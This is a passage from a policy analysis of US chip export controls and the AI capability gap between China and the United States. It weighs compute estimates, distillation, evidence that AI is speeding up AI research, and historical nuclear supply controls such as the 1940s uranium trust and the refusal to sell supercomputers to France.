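| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months (Barry) |

Percentage gaps from different sources are hard to compare. Bloomberg Intelligence reported a "record-low" gap of 6 percent for June, down from 9 percent in May, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, called a gap of about 3 percent the lowest on record. Both are higher than the 2.7 percent in Stanford's AI Index from April, so the three figures must come from different tests. Within Bloomberg's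 series, the gap did shrink, from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year to 6 percent in June.

Comparisons with public models also understate the American lead, because American developers hold some models back. CAISI tested one of these, Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On a benchmark that measures how well models turn known software flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent, GPT-5.5 41 percent and GLM-5.2 21 percent.

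### The gap in chips

Chris McGuire's estimate that Huawei will produce about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 is one of the higher ones. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith 2026), testimony to a Senate committee, cites an estimate of 1 to 2 percent from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The institute converted output into the equivalent number of Nvidia B300 chips and got 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei and 6.89 million for the United States. The estimates differ partly because McGuire compared Huawei with Nvidia alone, while the institute compared it with all American output.

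Huawei's chips are also individually much weaker than Nvidia's. Feith, a fellow at the Hudson Institute who favours strict controls, cites McGuire's December 2025 finding that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. From the two companies' published plans, McGuire projected that the gap could reach 17-fold by 2027. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which went on sale around March 2026, still trails Nvidia's H100 from 2022. These comparisons are more reliable than the output figures, because chipmakers publish specifications but outsiders must estimate how many chips Huawei can make.

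Huawei is catching up with Nvidia in chip sales in China. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips there, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped 572,000, up 86 percent, according to IDC figures in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). Huawei's Eric Xu said in the autumn that its Ascend chips were already outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). IDC's figures put Nvidia ahead in the first half of the year, but Huawei may have overtaken it since. The shipment figures don't account for how fast each company's chips are.

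The AI Futures Project estimates that China has 15 percent of the world's compute, a fifth of the American share. Huawei makes only a few percent as much computing power as American companies do. Other Chinese chipmakers together ship nearly as many AI chips as Huawei, but even twice Huawei's output would be far less than a fifth of what American companies make. China must therefore have got most of its compute from foreign chip designers or foreign factories.

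### How to stay close with a tenth of the compute

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. The essay examines whether a developer can make up for such a gap by using its compute more efficiently. Greater efficiency offsets any of the gap only if it helps the poorer developer more than the richer one.

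Chinese developers have invented some efficient methods, but Epoch AI doubts that they invent them faster than American developers, who can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Copying methods is easier than inventing them. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months despite having limited information. But American developers can copy Chinese developers' methods too, especially when they publish their models. Copying also takes time, because even a developer that understood a rival's new model on the day of its release might need three months to train its own, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime.

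Distillation favours the follower more clearly, because only the follower has a stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI reports that when DeepSeek trained smaller models on the outputs of its own R1, one with 7 billion parameters scored 93 percent on a standard mathematics benchmark, close to R1's 97. On a harder mathematics contest, it scored 56 percent to R1's 80, so distillation transfers some skills much better than others. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed for broad capability several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it.

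Distilling R1 takes only about 4 billion tokens, or fragments of text. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens that way. Export controls on chips do nothing to prevent this. Feith complained in June that the administration had described the problem in a White House memo in April but had not acted on it.

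Chinese companies also use American chips outside China. Feith notes that they have rented them in data centres in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and Virginia. He believes that Chinese subsidiaries abroad were able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips for months before the May 2026 guidance, and asks why BIS would otherwise have needed to issue it. Nobody has published a reliable total for rented compute or for these purchases, and estimates of chips inside China leave both out.

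Inside China, companies have drawn on smuggled chips and on stockpiles, including the chip dies that TSMC made for Huawei in breach of the controls. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, was about a third of China's total compute, which implies a total of around 2 million. RAND valued the TSMC dies at about a million H100s. If both figures are right and Huawei had used all the dies, the chips that China had bought legally or made itself would account for only about a sixth of its compute. That seems too low, given how many chips Nvidia has sold there.

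Even a leak that large would not change the lag much. If a third of China's compute was smuggled, stopping the smuggling would have multiplied the American compute advantage by 1.5. By the earlier formula, that would add about two months to the lag if effective compute grows 12-fold a year, and a little over one month if it grows 50-fold.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, group these sources of capability by whether they would survive an American slowdown. Chinese talent, data and chips would. Distillation would help less and less if American developers stopped releasing better models. A six-month lag therefore does not mean that China would reach new capabilities six months later if the United States paused.

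### DeepSeek as a test

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI introduced o1, the first reasoning model. R1 came close to o1 on some benchmarks, and the shares of American chip companies fell sharply. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train R1 and guesses that OpenAI used ten times as many for o1. Critics of the chip controls saw R1 as proof that the controls had failed, since a Chinese company had almost matched the best American model after more than two years of restrictions.

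Supporters of the controls reply that R1 came too early to be a fair test. DeepSeek had trained it on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia could sell to China until BIS tightened the rules in October 2023. They argue that as developers need more compute, old stocks will run out and the controls will constrain them more. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, gave some support to this view. *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Allen, 2025) reports him saying that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results, because of the weaker chips.

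The record for the rest of 2025 mostly supports the reply. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November, took about as much compute to train as R1, released in January. Its more speculative estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 is about 16 times as high. On Epoch AI's capability index, Alibaba's Qwen3 reached 145 in July, and the models that Moonshot and DeepSeek released at the end of the year scored no higher. Over the same months, the best American score rose from 147 to 154. Around the end of the year, Tang Jie of Zhipu AI said that the gap might be widening.

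The evidence shifted again in 2026, when Tang's own company released GLM-5.2 and the lag that CAISI measured fell from eight months to six. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming tasks that had made Anthropic rich. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) calls it odd that American companies had "such a commanding resource lead" but could not pull away.

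So the controls may well have held Chinese developers back in 2025, but the lag did not keep growing as the reply would suggest. Possible reasons include Chinese companies getting more compute abroad during the year when exporters were unsure of the rules, better distillation, and Huawei's rising output. Moonshot evidently found enough chips to train K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and is larger than its Chinese rivals' recent models. Where it got them matters for judging the controls, because training on rented American chips would show a gap in enforcement, while training on Huawei's chips would show that China needs American chips less.

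### What China might have built

Gregory Allen of CSIS makes the boldest claim for the controls. He told a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that without them it was "possible, perhaps even likely" that China would have built the first cluster of a million AI chips. The largest cluster in March 2025 was American and had just over 200,000 chips.

At the prices Allen gives, $25,000 to $60,000 a chip, a million chips would cost $25 billion to $60 billion. Five American companies alone expected to spend more than $450 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. If Chinese companies had a quarter as much to spend, roughly the ratio of Chinese to American spending on AI chips in 2025, they could have pooled their money to pay for a million-chip cluster. China also has plenty of electricity. But American companies wanted such a cluster too and had more money, so China might not have built one first.

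Chinese executives say that chips are the main constraint. Liang said in July 2024 that "money has never been the problem for us", and blamed the bans on advanced chips. In May 2025 Wang Qi, a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business, said the shortage of chips and computing resources was the most severe problem. These statements are good evidence of a shortage, because executives have little reason to reveal a weakness to investors. They are weaker evidence of its cause, because American developers also say they are short of compute, and a company may find it easier to blame Washington than its own finances.

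Liang's company had the backing of a hedge fund, so it may not be typical. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI. Even if it had spent all of that on chips at Allen's lowest price, it could have bought only about 4,200. Z.ai can now raise far more money, because its value rose from $7 billion when it listed its shares in January 2026 to about $65 billion in July.

China's government has also limited imports. Feith testified that no H200s had reached China by April 2026, three months after BIS began to consider licences. He thought some officials in Beijing might want to force developers to use Huawei's chips, or buyers might be holding out for Blackwells. If Beijing would restrict purchases even without the American controls, ending those controls would give China less extra compute than Allen's scenario assumes.

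The evidence is better for an older set of controls, because it includes a period before they took effect. Allen recounts that in 2019 Huawei launched an AI chip made with TSMC's 7-nanometre process, then among the most advanced. Nvidia did not sell a 7-nanometre AI chip until 2020. That year, the first Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC. It had also kept China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, from receiving an ASML machine SMIC had ordered in 2018. By the end of 2025, SMIC was still making 7-nanometre chips and Huawei's best AI chip was five to eight times weaker than Nvidia's.

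Most chip designers have fallen behind Nvidia, and Huawei might have done so even with access to TSMC. But the timing and mechanism suggest that these controls caused much of the gap, since Huawei's chips stopped improving at the point where SMIC lacked the tools to make better ones. Allen considers the controls on chipmaking equipment the most important, but he thinks the chip controls have helped Chinese companies at some times and hindered them at others.

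### Forecasts that have come due

Wang Qi predicted in May 2025 that tighter American controls would widen the gap in AI adoption in the short term. This prediction was not properly tested, because the United States agreed to license the H20 again two months later. The gap between models widened in late 2025, but Wang's prediction was about how widely companies use AI, which is much harder to measure.

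The estimates of Huawei's output in 2026 can soon be checked. If Huawei ships as many chips in the second half of the year as in the first, the total will be about 1.14 million. If each chip is equivalent to between an eighth and a fifth of a B300, that is 143,000 to 229,000 B300s, or 2 to 3 percent of the Institute for Progress's figure for American production. This is mostly above the institute's range for Huawei and closer to McGuire's 4 percent, which is a share of a smaller total. But Huawei may be shipping chips made from its stock of TSMC dies, or many that are weaker than its best. In either case, its factories produced less than this calculation suggests.

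Other forecasts cover periods that have not ended. McGuire forecast a 17-fold gap in chip quality for 2027. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought it unlikely that the gap between American and Chinese AI would narrow much in the next two to three years. CAISI's results so far count slightly against that forecast because they show the gap narrowing by two months, but the next American release could reverse the change.

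Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. The rule on foreign data centres gives those already serving Chinese companies until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, so Chinese developers can keep training there for now. Any effect on their models will probably not show until later in 2027.

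## How long does denial have to last?

Exporters have to withhold the means to make a nuclear bomb for as long as a state wants one, because old bomb designs still work. People who want to preserve a lead in AI disagree about how long chip controls must last. Some think a few years will be enough, because AI will soon improve itself and make an early lead permanent, while others want controls to continue indefinitely. AI had begun to speed up AI research by late 2026, at least at one American company, but it is too early to see any effect on the lead over China. Chinese chipmakers probably won't match American output before the 2030s.

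### Outlasting the motive

Nuclear denial has to be permanent because a bomb design doesn't stop working as it ages. South Africa built its six warheads on the same principle as the Hiroshima bomb, which fired one piece of enriched uranium into another. The method was about 40 years old by then and would still have worked. The NPT's members also came to treat denial as permanent. The treaty originally had a 25-year term, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

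Temporary denial can still succeed if the state loses its motive before it can build a bomb. Suppose a state with free access to imports would need *T* years to build one, and controls add *D* years. The controls succeed if the motive disappears within *T + D* years, and otherwise they only postpone the bomb.

In Libya, the delay lasted until Muammar Gaddafi no longer wanted a bomb. He began looking for one soon after taking power in 1969, and China refused to sell him one. More than 30 years later, he had little more than centrifuge parts he could not use. By then, sanctions had damaged Libya's economy and he wanted normal relations with the West, so he gave up the programme in December 2003. Export controls deserve only part of the credit, since Libya managed the work badly and the United States had just invaded Iraq.

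Pakistan's reason for wanting a bomb outlasted the delay in getting one. Its leaders decided in 1972 to seek a bomb, after losing a war to India. France agreed to sell them a plant for separating plutonium, then backed out in 1978 under American pressure. This held up the plutonium route for years, but Pakistan was already working on enrichment and the rivalry with India continued. Pakistan tested its first weapons in 1998. The rivalry still has not ended, so even a 50-year delay would have been too short.

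An exporter cannot know in advance whether a buyer will give up its weapons programme, as Libya did, or build a bomb, as Pakistan did. A state that has given up its programme can also come to want weapons again, which is one reason suppliers still demand safeguards there.

### Four answers for a lead

If a country only wants to stay ahead, how long denial has to last depends on what the country expects its lead to achieve. It does not have to wait for its rival to lose interest.

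| Answer | How long controls must hold | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive period | Until some time between 2026 and 2030 | AI greatly speeds up AI research, and the rival cannot do the same |
| Standing policy | Indefinitely | A larger lead is always better, and compute keeps determining who leads |
| Window | Until the rival catches up | The leader uses the time for something that outlasts the lead |
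| Self-shortening control | Until the buyer can replace the imports | Denial makes the buyer replace them sooner |

These answers can be combined. Someone might believe, for example, that controls speed up Chinese chipmaking but that the decisive period will end before this matters.

### A few decisive years

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the case for a decisive period in a January 2025 essay. He wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would take millions of chips, according to extracts in the LessWrong post *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*. If China could not get that many, he argued, only the United States and its allies would have such models, at least for a while. AI could then help make smarter AI, so that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", according to 404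 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*. Amodei said it was unclear whether the American monopoly would last.

In a February 2025 interview with Schneider, who hosts the ChinaTalk podcast, Amodei said the critical period would come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. He agreed that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but considered this "almost irrelevant" because AI was moving so fast.

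Sebastian Mallaby reported a similar estimate on the 2026 CFR podcast. The head of a major AI lab had told him two or three years earlier that China only needed to be slowed for three or four years, even if the controls leaked, because the race would then be over. That period would end between 2026 and 2028. Smith and Burack (2025) also defend the controls as a way to prolong an American advantage "during a critical period" in *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, but they do not say when that period ends.

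Denial has to start early even if the decisive period is short. Chris McGuire pointed out on the podcast that if the United States sold chips until AI became very powerful and then stopped, the effect would take a few years to appear, because China would keep using the chips it had. Amodei told Schneider that he worried less about rented compute, which the owner can cut off instantly. After a sale, the buyer can keep using chips to train new models and chipmaking tools to make more chips.

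The argument also requires that the rival cannot repeat the acceleration. If better models speed up research, a rival that reaches the same models later should get the same boost. In the table, the leader's pace doubles when its rival is six months behind. The rival speeds up, if at all, when it reaches the model that sped up the leader. Each figure is the number of months the rival will need to reach the level the leader has at that point.

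| Years after the leader's pace doubles | Rival keeps the old pace | Rival's pace rises 1.5-fold | Rival's pace also doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 30 months | 14 months | 6 months |
| 3 | 42 months | 18 months | 6 months |

In the last column, the lag never grows, although twice as much progress now happens in six months as before. Chip controls could help produce the outcome in the middle column. Running thousands of AI researchers takes thousands of chips, so a rival with the same model but less hardware would get a smaller boost.

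The rival might also get the model sooner by stealing it. The LessWrong post argues that China and several other countries could steal the first such models almost immediately. One reply is that China would probably still lack the compute to run enough copies. McGuire raised the similar problem that distillation becomes more useful to Chinese developers as American models improve. He expected China to keep advancing, but he still expected the gap to widen.

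Mallaby doubted that faster research would settle the contest. A law firm that wants to use AI must get its clients' consent, protect their data and sign complicated contracts, and a better model does not remove those steps.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The best public evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Over 11 weeks between August and October 2026, a small METR team studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It examined data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the team's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI,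 which would mean that AI alone had made improvement about 1.8 times as fast.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the team includes other companies' models. Tasks with clear answers may be poor evidence about messier work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. But METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate, and some forecasters had expected much less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

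By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating parts of the work. Decrypt reported that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It also reported that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

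In November, however, The News International reported an interview in which Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The two statements can be partly reconciled, because if each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI could contribute a great deal and only keep progress steady. Kavukcuoglu may also have had later work in mind. But he still explains the gains differently from the report, which credited compute and organisation. The report is better evidence about the pace, because it rests on measurements and a chief executive has reason to make recent progress sound impressive.

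OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from the same month, describes coding agents as speeding up its research but performing unevenly. The three companies' evidence supports a real but modest acceleration, which may be much stronger at Anthropic than at Google. It does not yet show progress going "vertical", Mallaby's description of an intelligence explosion. That could change quickly. The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated from Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

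The lag between Chinese and American models does not yet show whether the acceleration favours the leader. Suppose American developers doubled their pace in October 2025, while Chinese developers, six months behind, kept to the old one. The measured lag would be only seven months in June 2026, because Chinese developers would have spent most of the time since October reaching levels that American developers had passed before the change. It would grow to 10 months in December and 13 by June 2027. The estimates of four to eight months for Chinese models released between April and August 2026 are therefore consistent with either a stable or a growing lead. If the lag is still about six months in mid-2027, either Chinese developers have sped up too or the American acceleration was smaller than METR thought.

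One part of Amodei's argument already looks weaker. He told Schneider that controls could not stop a company from getting tens of thousands of chips, but could prevent purchases on the scale of a million, which would cost close to $100 billion. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, and possibly far more. No single developer had them all, so Amodei may still be right about the largest clusters. But China as a whole has come much closer to "millions of chips" than his argument assumed.

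### A policy without an end

McGuire supports controls whether or not there will be a decisive period. On the podcast, he said that Biden's officials wanted the largest possible lead and had never tied the policy to an intelligence explosion. He thought that seeking the largest possible lead should remain the "enduring" American policy, since a bigger lead is better however powerful AI becomes. Before the 2022 rules, officials disagreed about whether more compute would keep producing better models. McGuire thought it likely but not certain, and judged the controls worthwhile either way.

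He also added a date to the argument that controls constrain China more as models need more chips, saying that by 2027 or 2028 China might not have enough compute at home to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. That would require frontier training runs to grow very quickly. If Huawei keeps its current pace, the chips it ships this year could do the work of nearly 400,000 Nvidia B200s, by RAND's conversion between the two companies' chips. To use them for a frontier training run, Chinese companies would have to pool them and stop using them to serve customers, which they have shown little sign of doing.

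An indefinite policy does not require withholding any particular chip forever. One of today's best chips will be too slow to matter much in ten years, whereas a 1960s centrifuge design is still useful to a state that wants a bomb. But officials have to keep revising the controls as the technology changes. McGuire complained that the Trump administration had not updated the restrictions on chipmaking tools, which Biden's officials had updated regularly.

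Political support may be harder to maintain than the technical advantage. According to Feith, the Trump administration drew up a rule extending restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by a restricted one, then shelved it when Beijing threatened to retaliate. The US also reversed its policy on the H20 chip twice in 2025. An international treaty and a shared norm help nuclear exporters keep controls in place for decades. Chip controls depend much more on who is president, so there is considerable risk in planning on them lasting forever.

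### How soon could China replace American chips?

Controls may also shorten the period in which they are effective. Horowitz and Kahn argued in AI Frontiers that export controls give buyers an economic incentive to find substitutes. A Chinese developer that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei money for research and customers who help it find faults.

Supporters of the controls reply that China was going to replace American chips anyway. Smith and Burack point out that China has spent over $150 billion on its chip industry since 2014, and that Xi Jinping called for "import substitution" in 2020, two years before the main chip rules. Beijing has even barred its companies from buying some Nvidia chips that the United States was willing to sell. Feith adds that China came to lead in solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls.

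These replies show that the Chinese government wanted self-sufficiency, but many Chinese companies preferred Nvidia's chips and bought as many as they could. The controls probably had little effect on Beijing's plans but made companies more willing to go along with them. But they also made those plans harder to carry out by restricting the machines that Chinese factories needed. Whether the controls speed up or delay Chinese self-sufficiency depends on which effect is larger.

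The output figures are rough. Smith and Burack cite an American official's estimate that Huawei could make just 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, while other estimates were closer to a million. IDC's figures imply that Huawei shipped about 308,000 in the first half of that year. So either the official's estimate was too low or Huawei was drawing heavily on its stock of chip dies from TSMC. Smith and Burack also cite reports that China might triple its advanced chip output in 2026. Huawei's shipments did not double in the first half of 2026, although other Chinese chipmakers may have grown faster.

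Huawei produces 1 to 4 percent as much computing power as its American rivals, so China would have to raise that ratio 25- to 100-fold to match them. If the ratio doubled every year, this would take about five to seven years, until 2031 to 2033. If it grew by half each year, it would take eight to 11 years, until 2034 to 2037, which is roughly when Amodei expected China to catch up. The gap in chip quality has recently been widening, so either path would require a change from the recent trend.

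China does not have to match American output to meet its own needs, however. It could become self-sufficient sooner by using less compute.

Chipmaking tools will probably take longest to replace. According to McGuire, five companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands make most advanced chipmaking equipment. SMIC still has no good substitute for the ASML machines that the United States kept it from buying, which is the best evidence that denial can last. But Feith notes that China still buys enormous volumes of other equipment, including from Japanese and Dutch suppliers and American firms that ship from abroad. Many of the Chinese chips that replace Nvidia's therefore come from factories full of foreign machines. Chinese output could grow much more slowly if allied governments cut off the machines and their servicing. Otherwise, Chinese factories can keep expanding while local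 toolmakers catch up.

If controls lead China to supply itself sooner, how much that matters depends on how long a government wants its lead to last. Suppose China could supply itself by 2035 instead of 2040. A government that expects the contest to be decided by 2030 would lose nothing, but one that wants a permanent lead would lose five years of it.

### What to spend a lead on

Horowitz and Kahn treat controls as a way to gain time before competitors catch up. They suggest using that time to extend the lead through investment or to capture more of the market. Both can help, but an extended lead still has to be defended, and customers can leave when a rival's product becomes as good.

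A lead is safer to rely on if the leader uses it to produce something that stays valuable after the rival catches up. If a hospital fixes a software flaw, the flaw stays fixed when attackers get a better model. A system for screening DNA orders also keeps its value, as does a reliable method for stopping AI systems from acting against their users' wishes. The leader doesn't have to guess when the lead will end, as long as it finishes the work before then. Safety methods can even be worth sharing. Amodei told Schneider that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods.

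Amodei has proposed using a lead to make time for safety work. If the United States were two years ahead, he said, its developers might spend six months making sure their own systems were safe and still be ahead. If the two countries were level, neither could slow down without falling behind. He saw export controls as a way to gain that lead without racing faster at home, though he admitted the plan might be futile.

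Current estimates put the lead at four to eight months, which is too short for this plan because a six-month delay would leave little or none of it. The delay might shrink the lead by less than six months, since Chinese developers who learn from American models would also slow down, though they would not stop. A full six-month loss would halve even the 12-month lead that Anthropic wants by 2028.

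One company can't use up the country's lead on its own either, because its American competitors would overtake it long before Chinese ones did. Amodei answered that a law could bind all American companies at once. But opponents of such laws say the laws would let China win, and he told Schneider that this argument was "absolutely correct". His plan therefore depends on the controls first producing a comfortable lead and Congress then passing the law.

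Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that countries should not give up safety rules to get ahead in AI. He says advantages in AI disappear within months, so a country would give up safety permanently for a temporary lead. He cites the performance gap between American and Chinese systems, which fell from nine to two percent in 13 months. A percentage gap is a poor guide to how far behind one country is in time, but that lag has been short too. He also disputes that rules slow companies down much, since clear ones can attract investment. His argument is an objection to waiting for a lead before writing the rules, not to export controls or to Amodei's plan, which would use the lead to make room for safety.

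Critics also doubt that the labs will slow down when the time comes. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Amodei called on the industry to slow down in September 2026, citing AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI. Yet METR's study, which ran until October, found that his own company, Anthropic, was moving about twice as fast as before. His call is consistent with that pace if Anthropic will slow down only when its competitors do, but that condition may never be met.

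A company's wish to stay ahead also makes it harder for outsiders to check how it is using its lead. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In August it had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible.

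Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, and crossing it could signal when to use the lead. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who went further in November and concluded that, by her reading of the policy, Anthropic's research had already reached "dramatic acceleration".

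## Were nuclear supply controls ever used to slow an already capable state?

The United States tried at least three times to slow a country that either had the bomb or had the science and industry to build one. In the 1940s, it joined Britain in trying to buy up the world's uranium before the Soviet Union could. In the 1960s and 1970s, it refused to sell France large computers for designing warheads, and in the 1980s and 1990s it limited supercomputer sales to India, Russia and China. The uranium scheme may have delayed the Soviet Union by a year or two, far less than the man who ran it expected. The computer controls kept fast machines out of weapons laboratories for years at a time, but there is little sign that they delayed any warheads.

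### Buying up the world's uranium

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted enough ore for American bombs and as little as possible for anyone else's. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) describes how his staff searched tens of thousands of documents and gathered information on more than fifty countries. In 1944, the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy rights to ore deposits. Belgium granted the Trust exclusive rights to the output of the Shinkolobwe mine in the Congo in 1945. Brazil and the Netherlands agreed not to let the Soviet Union have their uranium or their thorium, which a reactor can turn into another bomb material.

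The Soviet Union had no bomb yet, so this was partly an attempt to prevent acquisition. But Groves was trying to gain time against a great power that already had a bomb programme, and he told his superiors that complete control of the world's uranium was impossible.

Groves reported to the secretary of war, Robert Patterson, on 3 December 1945. His letter, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust* (1945), gives three very different figures for the uranium that the Trust's group of countries controlled.

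| Uranium source | Trust group's share | Where the rest was |
|---|---|---|
| Output of countries already producing | 97 percent | Not stated |
| Large, lower-grade deposits ready for early commercial development | 60 percent | Sweden |
| Large, low-grade deposits usable in ten years or more if cost did not matter | 35 percent | Russia and Argentina |

The museum gives the 97 percent as a share of the world's uranium ore, but Groves meant only the output of countries already mining it. Most of the uranium that could be mined over a longer period, and at any price, was outside the Trust's control. Groves thought the Soviet deposits would probably be unusable "unless costs of production are completely disregarded".

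American forecasts of the first Soviet bomb varied widely. According to *(W)Archives* (Houghton 2014), intelligence agencies thought 1953 was the most likely date, Groves predicted it would take 20 years, and President Truman thought it would never happen. In June 1948, Groves told readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviet Union could not have built a bomb in under ten years even if America had sent it complete blueprints at the end of the war. The Soviet Union tested one 14 months later, on 29 August 1949.

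### What Groves missed

Groves's forecast depended more on his low opinion of Soviet industry than on ore. In May and June 1945, he had heard from the companies that built the American plants. A DuPont official told him that Soviet mechanics let machinery "pound itself to death". Union Carbide's vice-president thought it would take the Soviet Union at least ten years to build a uranium enrichment plant like the one at Oak Ridge.

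DuPont's president, Walter Carpenter, gave a closer estimate of "at least four or five years" for a plant like Hanford, which made plutonium, provided that the Soviet Union had the basic plans. The first Soviet bomb used plutonium and exploded a little over four years later. Groves had a fairly good estimate for the plutonium route, but he publicly predicted a much longer delay. Houghton blames "mirror-imaging", the assumption that the Soviet Union would do everything the American way.

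Spies supplied much of what Carpenter's estimate assumed would be available. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed on the design of the Nagasaki bomb, which Soviet scientists copied. Donald Maclean, a British diplomat in Washington, told Moscow about the Trust.

The Soviet government also did what Groves had thought unlikely and mined poor ore at almost any cost, partly with forced labour. Its remote deposits in Tajikistan and Kazakhstan would take years to develop, so most of the early ore came from East Germany and Czechoslovakia. By 1948, the mines produced enough for industrial-scale enrichment, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

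Soviet teams had found another source in Germany in 1945, about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide left over from the German atomic project. Groves had assumed a country needed a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium to run an atomic project. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet programme, reportedly said the find saved about a year.

If 100 tonnes saved the programme a year, a uranium shortage was holding it back. But the Trust worsened the shortage only by the amount of ore that the Soviet Union would otherwise have bought, and Belgium might have refused to sell to Stalin anyway. The Trust probably delayed the programme by a year or two at most. The shortage also gave Moscow a reason to develop mines it controlled, and East Germany became one of the world's largest uranium producers. The Soviet Union would have wanted its own supply regardless, so the Trust probably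 did more to hasten this mining than to cause it.

### Computers for French warheads

France is a clearer case of slowing a capable state, because it had tested a bomb in February 1960. President Johnson's government opposed national nuclear forces outside NATO's control. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (NSAM 294, 1964) told officials to block help with French warheads or delivery systems. It covered exports, joint research and exchanges between companies if they were likely to significantly affect the "timing, quality or costs" of the French effort. It also covered anything that would identify the United States as a major supplier. The directive could prevent that identification without delaying the French bomb at all.

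Officials soon had to decide how much difference a particular sale would make. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*, written in late 1964 or soon after, Rusk considered a French request for 63 kg of uranium-235 under a 1959 defence agreement. He wanted to supply it because refusal would cause France "only minor technical inconvenience" and would look like a broken promise. No agreement between governments covered two computer sales, so the main question there was whether refusal would inhibit the French programme enough to justify interfering with trade. Rusk found these sales harder to judge and put off a recommendation.

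*Les supercalculateurs* (Mounier-Kuhn, 2013), a historian's lecture slides, describes how the French atomic energy commission, the CEA, became interested in the giant computers that Control Data and IBM announced in 1964. The US government refused to allow the sale. The slides date the refusal to May 1965, although another account puts it in May 1966. In October 1966, the French finance minister, Michel Debré, and the US Treasury secretary, Henry Fowler, reached a compromise under which the CEA's civilian side could buy the computers but its weapons division could not. The civilian side got a Control Data 6600 in October 1967 and an IBM 360/91 in 1968.

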